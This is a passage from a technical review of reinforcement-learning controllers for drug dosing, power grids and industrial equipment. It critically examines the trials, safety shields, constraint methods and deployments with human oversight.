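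Off-policy evaluation gave GLUCOSE an estimated return of 0.0 in the MIMIC-IV test group, compared with −1.29 for doctors. In eICU, the figures were −0.63 and −1.02, so the advantage fell from 1.29 to 0.39. One likely reason is that the researchers trained 200 policies and kept the one with the best result on the MIMIC-IV test patients, so some of its advantage there was probably luck that would not carry over to other hospitals. The eICU result is a fairer test, but it covers a small share of the available patients because the team had to exclude 4,838 whose medication records were unclear.

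The policy also gives little weight to later outcomes. Its discount factor is 0.67 per hour, so low glucose six hours after a dose counts about 9% as much as low glucose immediately after it. Desman and colleagues chose this discount factor because glucose can change quickly after surgery.

They then compared GLUCOSE with clinicians on 20 patients. Two endocrinologists, specialists in hormones and diabetes, wrote down the doses they would have given, after seeing each patient's whole day, including what happened after every real dose. The average of their answers became the reference. These were the average differences from it, in units an hour:

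| Source of the doses | MIMIC-IV, 10 patients | eICU, 10 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Treating clinicians | 1.97 | 2.24 |
| GLUCOSE | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| Senior intensive care doctors | 0.82 | 1.58 |
| Junior intensive care doctors | 1.15 | 2.15 |
| Nurse practitioners | 1.23 | 2.28 |

GLUCOSE's doses were significantly closer to the reference than the treating clinicians' doses were. They did not differ significantly from those of the other three groups of clinicians, even though those clinicians had also seen the whole day's data and GLUCOSE had only the information available at each hour. Two other senior doctors, who did not know where the doses came from, rated GLUCOSE's as comparable to or better than the clinicians' for safety and effectiveness.

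### Why a close match is not a benefit

A program's doses can be close to the specialists' on average even if one of them is dangerous. Suppose one program is 1 unit too high or too low in each of 20 hours, so its average error is 1 unit. Another matches the specialists exactly for 19 hours and then gives 10 units too many. Its average error is only 0.5 units, but it is the one likely to send a patient into a coma.

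We also don't know whether the reference doses were right. The endocrinologists could see how glucose responded to the doses patients received, but no patient received the doses the endocrinologists wrote down. If one of those doses would have caused low blood glucose, a program that copied it perfectly would have done so too.

Twenty patients are also too few to test for rare harm. About 7% of the patients in both databases had at least one low reading, so a random sample of 20 would contain only one or two such patients.

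Desman and colleagues found that time in range was highest when the doctors' doses happened to be close to those GLUCOSE would have recommended. This is some evidence that following GLUCOSE improves outcomes, but the same pattern could appear even if following it helped nobody. A stable patient may need almost no insulin, so the program and the doctor would probably agree, and glucose would stay in range whoever chose the dose. A sicker patient is both harder to dose and harder to keep in range.

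### Sixteen patients without a control group

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) went further in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, giving patients the doses that a learned policy recommended. Their system, RL-DITR, recommends insulin injections for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds poorly to it.

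The team used the records of 12,981 patients to build two models. The first predicts how a patient's glucose will change after each dose, and serves as a simulator. The second is the policy, which learns from three sources at once:

$$L = L_{\text{records}} + \varepsilon_1 L_{\text{simulated}} + \varepsilon_2 L_{\text{imitation}}$$

The first term favours recorded doses that led to good glucose readings. The second does the same for doses that the policy tries in the patient model. The third penalises any difference from the doctor's dose, to keep recommendations within a normal clinical range. This penalty matters because the patient model is not very accurate. Its predictions missed the true glucose reading by an average of 2.1 mmol/L (about 38 mg/dL).

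RL-DITR's reward follows a standard curve of glucose risk, with a sudden drop below 70. The three insulin programs score the same readings quite differently:

| Glucose, mg/dL | Zhu and colleagues | GLUCOSE, before dose penalty | RL-DITR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 80 | 0.5 | −0.83 | 0.48 |
| 110 | 0.5 | −0.31 | 1.00 |
| 160 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 200 | −0.8 | −0.40 | −0.50 |
| 250 | −0.8 | −1 | −1 |

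The scales differ, so scores can be compared only within a column. GLUCOSE scores a reading of 160 higher than one of 110, while RL-DITR does the reverse. Each gives readings of 50 and 250 the same score, which is surprising for systems meant to avoid lows. A hospital that adopted either policy would also be adopting its definition of good control.

Wang and colleagues tested the system in stages. Its average error relative to an expert panel's doses was 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for those with intermediate experience and 0.95 for senior doctors. They then installed it in a Shanghai hospital, where specialists reviewed 40 of its plans at the bedside. When the specialists repeated the review at least two weeks later, they were willing to adopt 77.5% of the plans, a higher share than the first time. Wang and colleagues interpreted the increase as growing trust,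 but trust can grow with familiarity whether or not the advice is good.

Finally, 16 patients received insulin according to RL-DITR for up to five days in 2022. A doctor confirmed the regimen twice a day and could reject it. The trial excluded people with dangerous complications of diabetes, planned surgery or pregnancy. Patients ate standard meals at regular times, had no scheduled exercise and kept taking their other diabetes drugs unchanged.

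| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mean glucose, finger-prick tests | 11.1 mmol/L | 8.6 mmol/L |
| Time between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time above 13.9 mmol/L | 10.6% | 0.9% |
| Time below 3.9 mmol/L | 1.2% | 1.3% |

No patient had severe low glucose, defined in the trial as a reading below 2.2 mmol/L or an episode requiring another person's help.

These are good results, but the patients might have improved just as much under ordinary care. People often enter hospital when their glucose is unusually high, and regular meals, close monitoring and daily changes to insulin would tend to lower it whoever chose the doses. An estimate made when planning the trial makes this a serious possibility. To decide how many patients they needed, Wang and colleagues used earlier studies and their hospital's records to estimate that glucose would start at about 11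 mmol/L and fall by 2.5 mmol/L when doctors adjusted the insulin. Under RL-DITR, it started at 11.1 mmol/L and also fell by 2.5 mmol/L.

Doctors accepted 90.2% of the program's recommendations, so the results reflect the decisions of both the program and the doctors. If the doses they rejected included the most dangerous ones, the program alone would have done worse.

A group of 16 patients is also too small to rule out severe lows. Even if 17% of such patients would have one during treatment, there is about a 5% chance that none of the 16 would.

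### What a control group adds

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025) reports a larger trial, begun in 2021, that randomly assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to another computerized insulin system or to senior specialists for five days. The control group makes the trial's design useful here, but the abstract describes the system only as artificial intelligence and doesn't explain how it learned, so the trial can't count as evidence for reinforcement learning.

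Patients in the computer group spent 76.4% of the time in range, compared with 73.6% for patients treated by specialists. The difference was only 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. Without a control group, the 76.4% might have looked like a large benefit from the system.

The researchers had decided beforehand that the system would pass if they could rule out that it was more than 6 points worse than specialists, and it passed. Matching senior specialists would be valuable in a hospital that has few of them.

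The trial found no significant difference in adverse events, but it was still small for judging rare ones. Even if no one in a group of 75 patients had a severe low, the true risk could plausibly be as high as about 4%.

RL-DITR has not clearly passed a test of this kind. Wang and colleagues call for a large randomised trial at several hospitals, and Desman and colleagues say that GLUCOSE should first run silently alongside normal care before a prospective trial. A PubMed search in October 2026 found no randomised trial of a drug-dosing policy trained by reinforcement learning, but a single search could easily have missed one.

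### Propofol and the fifteen volunteers

Researchers tested a learned dosing policy on people before these insulin systems existed. In *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014) used one to control propofol, an anaesthetic given through a drip, and keep 15 healthy volunteers unconscious at Stanford. Too little propofol can leave a patient aware during surgery, and too much can suppress breathing and lower blood pressure.

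The program aimed for a set value of the bispectral index, a score computed from the brain's electrical activity that runs from 0 (no activity) to 100 (fully awake). Every five seconds, it chose one of 15 infusion rates based on how far the index was from the target and whether it was rising or falling. Doctors could check RL-DITR's doses before patients received them, but nobody can approve a new dose every five seconds, so much of this program's safety had to come from its design and from testing beforehand.

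Propofol is hard to control because it takes almost three minutes to reach its peak effect and the program cannot remove it from the body. The program had to learn that it could lighten the anaesthetic only by stopping the drug and waiting.

It learned this on a simulated man of 21, in 50 million episodes of 5,000 seconds each. This was nearly 8,000 years of simulated anaesthesia, and it took about a week to run on a desktop computer. The researchers varied how quickly the drug reached the simulated brain by up to 25% either way. In their simulation, that variation alone could move the deepest reading after one fixed dose from 54 to 77. Real people vary more. In an earlier study of 18 healthy volunteers, this rate ranged from about half the average to almost one and a half times the average.

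The team took several precautions before the main study:

- They tested the finished policy on simulated patients of different ages, sizes and drug sensitivities, with measurement noise and the disturbance of surgery.
- They capped the infusion at 6 ml a minute, or 60 mg of propofol.
- They obtained approval from an ethics board, recruited only healthy people and ran the sessions in surgical facilities.

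In pilot tests on people, the program still swung between giving too much and too little propofol, because the drug took effect with a delay and the readings were both noisy and smoothed, which together threw off the dosing. The researchers fixed this by changing how the program represented the error and its direction.

The reward was the negative of the distance from the target, so it penalized being 10 points too deep as much as being 10 points too light. The discount factor was 0.69 per five-second step, so an error one minute ahead counted only about 1% as much as an immediate one, even though the drug peaks much later. The program probably had to rely on the direction of change to avoid overshooting.

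Moore and colleagues report more accurate and stable control than earlier published studies of anaesthesia, but those studies are a weak substitute for a control group because their patients and conditions were different. Volunteers who aren't having surgery are also easier to keep at a steady depth of anaesthesia, because an incision can suddenly make the same amount of propofol inadequate. Moore and colleagues call for more rigorous clinical study.

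Later studies have mostly gone back to simulation. *A Systematic Literature Review of Precision Anesthesia Through Machine Learning* lists three reinforcement learning controllers for propofol published between 2023 and 2025, all tested in simulation. Automatic controllers that don't use reinforcement learning have had larger tests. Liu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, randomly assigned 180 surgical patients to propofol with or without automatic feedback from the bispectral index, and found better control with the feedback.

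### Warfarin and blood pressure

Warfarin prevents blood clots, but too much causes bleeding. Doctors adjust the dose using a clotting test called the INR. Several groups have learned warfarin dosing policies from patient records, and *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy* (Fülöp, Tóth and colleagues, 2025) reviews them along with other machine learning methods.

One study estimated from patient records that 80.8% of patients would have been excellent responders under the learned policy, compared with the 41.6% who actually were under doctors' care. In another study, 98.55% of a policy's doses were within 20% of the target dose. This result has the same weakness as GLUCOSE's match with endocrinologists, because it measures agreement with a dose and provides little evidence about bleeding or clots.

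The largest of these studies, *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning*, does examine clinical outcomes. Petch and colleagues used records from 28,232 patients with an irregular heartbeat who had taken warfarin in four large drug trials. Fülöp and colleagues report that each 10% increase in agreement with the policy was associated with a 6.78% improvement in time within the INR range and an 11% lower rate of a combined measure of bad outcomes.

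This comparison is not randomised, even though the data come from randomised trials, because those trials randomly assigned patients to warfarin or a different drug, not to doses that agreed or disagreed with the policy. A patient who eats regularly, takes every tablet and has no other illness is easier to dose, so the doctor and the policy may agree more often, and the same patient may also have fewer strokes.

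Fülöp and colleagues estimate that the 11% reduction could prevent about 11 adverse events per 1,000 patient-years. In this estimate, they treat the association as an effect of the policy. Elsewhere they are much more cautious, noting that only three of their 14 studies reported any safety outcome and that none was large enough to detect a difference in major bleeding. They conclude that the balance of risks and benefits remains unknown.

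Blood pressure treatment is harder to evaluate because its main benefits, fewer heart attacks and strokes, can take years to appear. *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Marrero, 2026) therefore compares policies by calculating quality-adjusted life years, which count both the length and quality of life. The method groups US adults by heart risk and finds the person in each group with the highest expected result. Training then pulls the others' predicted outcomes towards that person's.

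Chen and Marrero report that their method yields more quality-adjusted life years than other learned policies, and more consistent results within groups. These gains are predictions for modelled patients, so they depend on the model of how drugs affect heart attacks and strokes. The method also assumes that people in a group are alike in the traits that affect how well a treatment works. If the patient with the best results does well because of a trait the model omits, copying that patient's treatment could give others the wrong drugs for years before the harm became visible.

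## Keeping a power grid within its limits

Engineers can usually calculate what an action will do to a power grid before anyone takes it, whereas nobody can calculate exactly what a dose of a drug will do to a patient. Engineers can do this because they know the equipment and the physics of electric current. They also know the grid's limits in advance, so a computer can check each of a learned policy's decisions against those limits.

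### Voltage, line loading and the loss of a line

Electrical equipment works properly only near its intended voltage. Low voltage can stall motors, and high voltage can damage equipment. Engineers call the intended voltage 1.0 per unit, so 0.95 per unit is 5% below it. Jin (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid*, gives 0.95 to 1.05 per unit as an example of a permitted band.

Each power line can carry only so much current without overheating. Line loading is the current as a percentage of that limit. An overloaded line sags as it heats up, and it goes out of service if it touches a tree or its protective switch opens.

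A power grid can be unsafe even when every line is well below its limit, because when a line fails, its power moves to the remaining lines almost at once. Suppose two identical lines supply a town and each is 60% loaded. If one fails, the other jumps to 120%. Operators therefore aim for N-1 security, which means that the grid would stay within its limits after losing any one component. In this example, each line could be at most 50% loaded.

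Jin suggests limiting the average total penalty for line heating, where occasional breaches can be acceptable, and the average penalty at each step for voltage. Because both limits apply only to averages, some designers add a check that corrects or blocks individual actions.

### Training a policy to hold the voltage

On a sunny day, solar panels can push the voltage on a local grid too high, and in the evening, charging cars can pull it too low. The inverters that connect solar panels to the grid can counteract this with reactive power, which flows back and forth without delivering energy. An inverter raises the voltage at its location by supplying reactive power and lowers the voltage by absorbing it.

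A constrained policy could learn to control the inverters in five steps:

1. Read the demand, the solar output and the voltage at each bus, or connection point.
2. Choose how much reactive power each inverter supplies or absorbs.
3. Calculate the reward, which is higher when the lines waste less power as heat.
4. Record a cost of 1 if any bus is outside the voltage band, and 0 otherwise.
5. Update the policy and the Lagrange multiplier, then repeat.

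The benchmark *PowerZooJax* (2026) compares policies of this kind that control batteries, solar panels and flexible electricity use. With a band of 0.94 to 1.06, every method had almost no violations, and neither did a grid with no control at all. The researchers then narrowed the band and counted again:

| Method | Steps with a violation, per episode |
|---|---|
| No control | 8.73 |
| Constrained policy | 7.94 |
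| Fixed rule that responds to local voltage | 5.97 |
| Unconstrained policy | 4.91 |

When scored against the narrower band, the constrained policy did worse than both the unconstrained policy and the fixed rule. This was not a fair test of constrained learning, because narrowing the band changed only the scoring, not the policies' decisions, and the constrained policy had not learned to respect the narrower limit. The wider band was so easy to satisfy that the multiplier probably had few violations to respond to during training. Still, the result shows that a policy trained to respect one limit may offer little protection if an operator later tightens it.

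An easy test can also make a policy look more capable than it is. *Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested a controller called Grid Mind on a standard 14-bus model in tens of thousands of scenarios, with promising results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Electric Transmission Voltage Control* (2020) re-examined the experiment and found that the controller had learned just two sets of generator voltage settings, which were enough for every scenario. Any test of a voltage policy should therefore include a fixed setting as a comparison.

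*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) used a larger model, with 118 buses and highly variable operating conditions. Its policy changes the grid's topology, meaning how its equipment is connected. The monthly voltage violation ratio was between 0.015 and 0.043 without intervention and stayed below 0.005 with the policy, though some violations remained. If the ratio measures time, 0.005 would be about 44 hours a year.

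### Moving an action to the nearest permitted one

A projection corrects the policy's action before it reaches the grid. It solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \|a-\tilde a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{\min} \le V_i + \sum_j S_{ij}\,a_j \le V_{\max} \;\text{ for every bus } i$$

Here $\tilde a$ is the proposed change, $V_i$ is the present voltage at bus $i$, and $S_{ij}$ is how much one unit of change at inverter $j$ would raise that voltage.

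Suppose a bus has a voltage of 1.03, with an upper limit of 1.05. An extra 100 units of reactive power from the first inverter would raise the bus voltage by 0.01, and an extra 100 from the second would raise it by 0.005. The policy proposes 200 extra units from each, which would bring the voltage to 1.06. The nearest permitted action is 120 extra units from the first inverter and 160 from the second. The projection cuts the first inverter's increase by twice as much as the second's because the first has twice the effect on the voltage.

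That action puts the predicted voltage exactly on the limit, so a small error could push the real voltage over it. If both inverters affected the voltage 10% more strongly than the model assumed, the real voltage would be 1.052. The numbers $S_{ij}$ are approximations that change with the state of the grid, so a careful designer would project to a slightly lower limit, such as 1.045.

In *面向主动配电网的安全多智能体深度强化学习电压优化控制*, Mei, Kou and colleagues (2023) used a safety layer based on these sensitivities during and after training. In simulations of a 33-bus local grid, their method met the voltage limits and wasted 4.18% less power than a standard learning method without the layer.

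One possible reason is that the safety layer makes the task easier to learn. *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) explains that a policy with such a layer avoids voltage penalties during training, so training can focus on reducing costs. One of the two penalty-trained policies in that study never fully eliminated small spikes in violations.

A control barrier function works differently, by limiting how fast the grid may approach a limit. For a line with loading $\rho$, the remaining room is $h = 1 - \rho$. The rule is:

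$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-\kappa)\,h_t$$

If $\kappa$ is 0.5, each action may use at most half of the remaining room. A line at 92% could go to 96% in the next step, then 98%, then 99%. This gives the controller time to respond before it runs out of safe actions. Kushwaha and colleagues cite work by Cheng and colleagues that combined barrier functions with reinforcement learning to keep machines within their force limits during learning.

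### Cutting off customers in an emergency

Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021) put the barrier in the reward instead. In *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems*, the reward falls towards minus infinity as the grid approaches a safety limit. This steers the policy away from danger during training, but it can't block a bad action after training.

Vu and colleagues used this reward to train a policy for load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of some customers to save the rest of the grid. After a short circuit, stalled motors can draw so much current that the voltage stays low for several seconds. Load shedding should disconnect enough demand to avoid a possible voltage collapse without cutting off customers unnecessarily. They tested the policy in simulation on a 39-bus grid and report that it also adapted to faults not included in its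 training.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency LoadShedding of Power Systems* (2020) gives more detail about a constrained policy for the same task. The simulated grid had 39 buses and 10 generators. At each step, the policy could disconnect up to 20% of the initial demand at each of buses 4, 7 and 18. The researchers tested the policy on a severe fault at bus 4 and on a fault at bus 7 that was not used in training.

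The safe policy met the standard for voltage recovery better than the ordinary one, and restored the voltage at buses 4, 7, 8 and 18 as required. But an operator can't tell from recovery after two faults how often the policy would fail across the thousands that could happen. The 20% limit also applies only to each step, so five steps could disconnect every customer at a bus.

### Simulating the action first

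A shield tests each action in a simulator before the grid carries it out:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The shield copies the present state of the grid into the simulator, applies the action and calculates the loading of every line.
3. If every line is within the limit, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the shield tries another action or uses a fallback, such as leaving the grid alone.

Suppose a line is at 92% of its capacity. The shield predicts that the policy's first choice would raise the loading to 104%, so it rejects that action. The second choice would raise the loading to 97%, so the shield allows it.

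Now suppose the real loading can be up to 5% higher than the prediction. The second action could then bring the line to 97 × 1.05, or about 101.9%, so the shield has approved an overload. To prevent this, the shield has to reject any prediction above

$$\frac{100\%}{1.05} \approx 95.2\%$$

With that margin, it would reject both actions. If it predicts that the loading will stay at 92% without any action, the actual loading would be at most 96.6%, so leaving the grid alone is safe.

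The right margin depends on how the shield makes its predictions. Britain's grid operator, NESO, says in *Network Topology Optimisation* that a simplified calculation of power flows is typically within 1% to 2% of the full one, but can be wrong by up to about 25%. Allowing for a 2% error means setting the threshold at about 98%, while allowing for a 25% error means setting it at 80%, which the line at 92% already exceeds. The shield would then have to reject every action that leaves the line there, including doing nothing, so it also needs a rule for choosing the least bad action.

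Many existing tools use the simplified calculation to find promising actions and the full calculation to check them. NESO describes this as a mature method. The full calculation takes about 18 times as long on a network the size of Britain's, so it makes sense to run it only on the most promising actions.

A shield also enforces only the limits it checks. *Coordinated Frequency Control through Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes policies trained to keep a grid's frequency, the rate at which its current alternates, close to the required 50 or 60 cycles a second. In tests with data from the East China Grid, three policies solved every frequency problem but left lines overloaded in 68, 86 and 16 cases.

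### A shielded controller under line failures

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) combined a shield with a two-level controller. A learned policy at the upper level proposes an action, and the lower level simulates the action one step ahead and blocks it if it would overload a line. The aim was to keep the grid within its limits however good or bad the policy was.

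The tests used Grid2Op, which simulates power flows, line limits and changes in demand. Researchers often use it for a competition series that the French grid operator RTE launched in 2019, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Malik trained the policies on a small 14-bus grid, where each action either disconnected one line or did nothing.

Each test lasted up to 200 steps, which is less than 17 hours at the competition's usual five minutes per step, and ended early if the grid collapsed. In the stress tests, Malik forced a line out of service and ran 20 episodes with each controller. Malik used the large grid to test whether policies would work on a grid they had not been trained on.

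| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Average peak loading | Actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, normal conditions | Ordinary policy, no shield | 164.3 | 92% | – |
| | Ordinary policy, shield | 187.6 | 89% | – |
| | Random actions, shield | 102.1 | 96% | – |
| Small grid, line failure | Ordinary policy, no shield | 50.4 | 121% | 0 |
| | Ordinary policy, shield | 158.0 | 114% | 23.6 |
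| | Two-level policy, shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Ordinary policy, no shield | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| | Safety check only | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| | Two-level policy, no shield | 200 | 98% | 0 |
| | Two-level policy, shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

With the shield, the ordinary policy survived about three times as long after a line failure, but its peak loading still averaged 114%, so the shield did not keep the grid within its limits. According to the paper's appendix, the shield replaces a blocked action with no action. This is one likely reason for the result, since doing nothing can't relieve an overload that the line failure has already caused.

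Choosing actions at random with a shield kept the grid running for only about half the episode, even in normal conditions. Each disconnection can pass a one-step check and still leave fewer routes for the power, until no safe action is left. Checking several steps ahead might prevent this, and Malik suggests it for future work.

The two-level controller had the best results after a line failure, but the shield can't explain much of that. It blocked an action only once in every four episodes, so the policy made almost all the decisions unaided. Malik did not report how the two-level policy performed after a line failure without the shield, which would show how much the shield added. It is also unclear what made this policy better than the ordinary one. Both chose from the same actions, and the only lower level the appendix describes is the shield.

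On the large grid, all four controllers survived every step. The ordinary policy without a shield had an average peak loading of 88%, compared with 87% for the full system. This test seems to have used only five episodes per controller, so the difference means very little. Malik concludes that ordinary reinforcement learning is insufficient for grid control, but bases this on the 14-bus stress test.

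Shielding was also easier in the tests than it would be on a real grid, because the shield could use the test simulator's own model to predict what would happen next. The main text sets the limit at 100% loading, but the appendix gives 98%, which would leave room for a prediction error of only about 2%. Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need fast, reliable models or conservative approximations.

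Malik does not describe a check for N-1 security either. The large grid has 59 lines, so there are 60 possible actions, including doing nothing. Checking each action against the loss of every remaining line would take about 3,500 power-flow calculations per decision. A practical shield would probably check only the most promising actions.

The paper looks like an unfinished draft, because the text still contains a note about replacing two figures. Its results are worth testing again, but they are too weak to support the claim that the design is ready for a real grid.

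### What operators have allowed

A search in October 2026 found no grid operator that lets a learned controller change a live grid without a person's approval. It did find one prototype in a working control centre. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes a program at the State Grid company in Jiangsu, China, that exchanges data with the operator's energy management system every five minutes. The policy takes less than 20 milliseconds to choose actions for controlling voltage and reducing power losses. The paper reports only numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid, which do not show that anyone carried out the program's decisions.

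Operators more often use software for advice. For its review, NESO interviewed nine grid operators and six suppliers of tools that recommend changes to a grid's topology. It found partly developed tools in operation at 13 grid operators. In most cases, support staff run the simulations and advise the control room. One such tool in North America has saved $100 million in congestion costs, but NESO does not credit the saving to reinforcement learning. Only a handful of operators had begun to introduce any machine learning, and NESO warns that learned methods can fail when the network changes.

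The Dutch-German operator TenneT is developing a "Control Room of the Future". Jan Viebahn, its lead data scientist, told VU Amsterdam that the project combines human and computer intelligence, with a dashboard that gives operators an overview of the whole system. *White paper L2RPN 2023* (Artelys, 2024) says Artelys is building a tool for TenneT that prepares topology plans a day ahead. That leaves operators time to examine a plan before using it.

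Other projects have not reached a live grid. Jendrian (2026) demonstrated a learned adviser for control rooms on a benchmark network. The German utility Stadtwerk am See helped develop prototype controllers for low-voltage grids, but NS Energy's *DSOs Turn to AI for Grid Stability* reports that the project simulated grid control with data from an industrial estate. According to the article, many local operators could not use such a controller because they lack the equipment to measure the state of individual lines.

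Operators have also helped researchers build more realistic tests. Staff from the grid operators RTE, National Grid ESO and 50Hertz contributed to *RL2Grid* (2025), a benchmark that adds operators' own control rules and safety limits to the simulated tasks. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to several controllers that each manage part of a grid.

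NESO has proposed a cautious timetable for its own control room. The first working version, planned for March 2028, would use conventional optimisation to relieve overloaded lines, and a support team would help operators use it. Deep learning would remain in a separate research programme.

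## Running a learned controller on working equipment

Grid operators have been slow to let learned controllers act without a person's approval, but a few companies and laboratories have gone further with other equipment. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests by DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane on the cooling plants of two sites. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a learned adviser built for the boilers of four Chinese coal-fired power stations. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, announced that a learned policy had run a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant.

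The other two cases are tokamaks, doughnut-shaped fusion research machines that use magnets to hold plasma, an electrically charged gas, away from the walls. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) controlled the shape of the plasma in TCV, a Swiss machine. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent a dangerous instability in DIII-D, in San Diego.

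| Equipment | Main danger | Length of test | Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooling plants | Water too warm, chillers switching too often | Three months each | Old controller, on alternate days | 9% and 13% less energy |
| Coal-fired boilers | Unsafe pressure or temperature, pollution | One to two hours | Same boiler at the start | Efficiency up by at most 0.31 to 0.65 points |
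| Distillation column | Wrong liquid level, substandard product | 35 days, later almost a year | Manual control | 40% less steam |
| TCV plasma | Loss of position, too much current in the coils | About a second | Target current and shape | Both within the desired accuracy |
| DIII-D plasma | Sudden loss of the plasma | Several seconds | Earlier runs | Fewer sudden losses |

The two fusion papers appeared in *Nature* after peer review, and the boiler study is a conference paper. The cooling results come from a technical report by the companies' staff, and the chemical plant's results come from press releases. In all five cases, the people who built the controller also reported how well it worked.

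### Going live in stages

JSR's distillation column heats a mixture to separate two substances with similar boiling points. Rain or snow can upset it by suddenly changing the air temperature. Conventional automatic control couldn't cope, so operators set the valves by hand. Yokogawa and JSR spent 18 months preparing and testing a replacement:

1. They built a simulator from the plant's design data and trained the policy in it.
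2. They ran the policy on past operating data and checked what it would have done when problems occurred.
3. They ran it on live data and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions.
4. They let it control the valves, with the plant's existing safety equipment still in place.
5. They ran it for 35 days, and after a maintenance shutdown they continued the test until it had lasted almost a year.

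The protections in step 4 were ordinary engineering safeguards that work even if the learned policy is wrong. They included emergency shutdown devices, a plan for dealing with a program failure, and interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold.

Yokogawa says that the 35-day run needed "basically" no human intervention, and in a later announcement (Yokogawa, 2023) that no problems occurred over the longer test. In neither announcement does it report how often an operator stepped in, an interlock acted or the liquid level left its permitted range, so "no problems" could mean either that no limits were broken or that none of the breaches mattered.

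DeepThermal, the boiler system, recommends settings, and an operator decides whether to apply them. A screen shows each current setting with the recommended one below it, in red if the gap is large and yellow if it is moderate. Zhan and colleagues describe the system as deployed in four power stations, but "deployed" here means that staff could see its advice in the control room.

Luo and colleagues' cooling policy acted without approval of each decision, but it controlled the machinery only indirectly, by choosing targets for the existing controllers. For example, it might set a target water temperature of 44°F, which the chiller's own controller would then work to reach. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* lists this as one of four roles for a learned policy, which can also tune an existing controller, replace it, or work alongside a predictive model.

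The old rule-based controller also remained in charge by default, and an operator had to flip a switch before the plant would accept the policy's choices. Control returned to the old rules automatically if the policy broke a limit by more than a tolerable amount or failed to find any permitted action. Staff at either company could switch the policy off if its choices made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to switch it back on by hand.

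This kind of fallback needs time to work. The old controller can recover a cooling plant whose water is slightly too warm, because the building heats up slowly. It would be much less useful on a machine that can fail within a few milliseconds.

### How the cooling policy stayed within its limits

Large buildings are often cooled by chilled water from a central plant. Every five minutes, the BCOOLER policy chose up to 12 plant settings, such as water temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers in use. It had to respect 59 limits on the settings and 24 on the resulting sensor readings.

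Limits on settings are easy to guarantee. If a chiller's target must be between 40°F and 52°F, the program never considers 53°F. Limits on readings are harder, because the program has to predict what each choice will do. BCOOLER worked in four steps:

1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings that respect the 59 limits.
2. Use ten neural networks to predict the energy use and the relevant sensor readings over the next 15 minutes.
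3. Reject any combination that might break one of the other 24 limits.
4. Choose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, allowing for uncertainty.

For an upper limit $u$, a combination passed the third step only if

$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the ten predictions, $\sigma$ is their spread, and $\alpha$ was 1. Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F and the average prediction is 44.6°F. A spread of 0.3 gives a total of 44.9°F, so the combination passes, but a spread of 0.6 gives 45.2°F, so the program rejects it. The networks' predictions usually differ more for unfamiliar settings, so this check adds caution much as conservative offline learning does. The check fails if all ten networks make the same mistake.

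The policy also experimented on the real plant in 5% of its decisions, favouring settings whose energy use was promising but uncertain. These experiments had to pass the same checks, which made them much safer than the random actions of ordinary trial and error.

Luo and colleagues wrote rules, based on engineering knowledge and past data, to decide how many chillers to run, instead of leaving that decision to the neural networks. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. A program relying on those predictions might turn off a chiller and leave the building too warm an hour later.

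Writing down the limits was difficult too. The building managers could recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to list every limit in mathematical form. Some limits conflicted, which left the program with no permitted action. Others prevented the new controller from taking useful actions that the old one took. Luo and colleagues worked with Trane to relax such limits during the project.

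The BCOOLER paper reports how often the controller satisfied each limit on sensor readings at one of the two sites. It did so most of the time, about as often as the old controller. These figures are more informative than a bare claim of safety. But the team changed some limits that were too tight, so part of any improvement could come from the new definitions.

One of BCOOLER's successes also shows how a faulty sensor can weaken a limit. A sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the 45°F limit applied. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as a useful correction, which it is if the main sensor was right. If the chiller's sensor was right, the water was at 47°F and only appeared to meet the limit. A second sensor on the main pipe would have shown which reading was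 correct.

### Learning from equipment that always ran the same way

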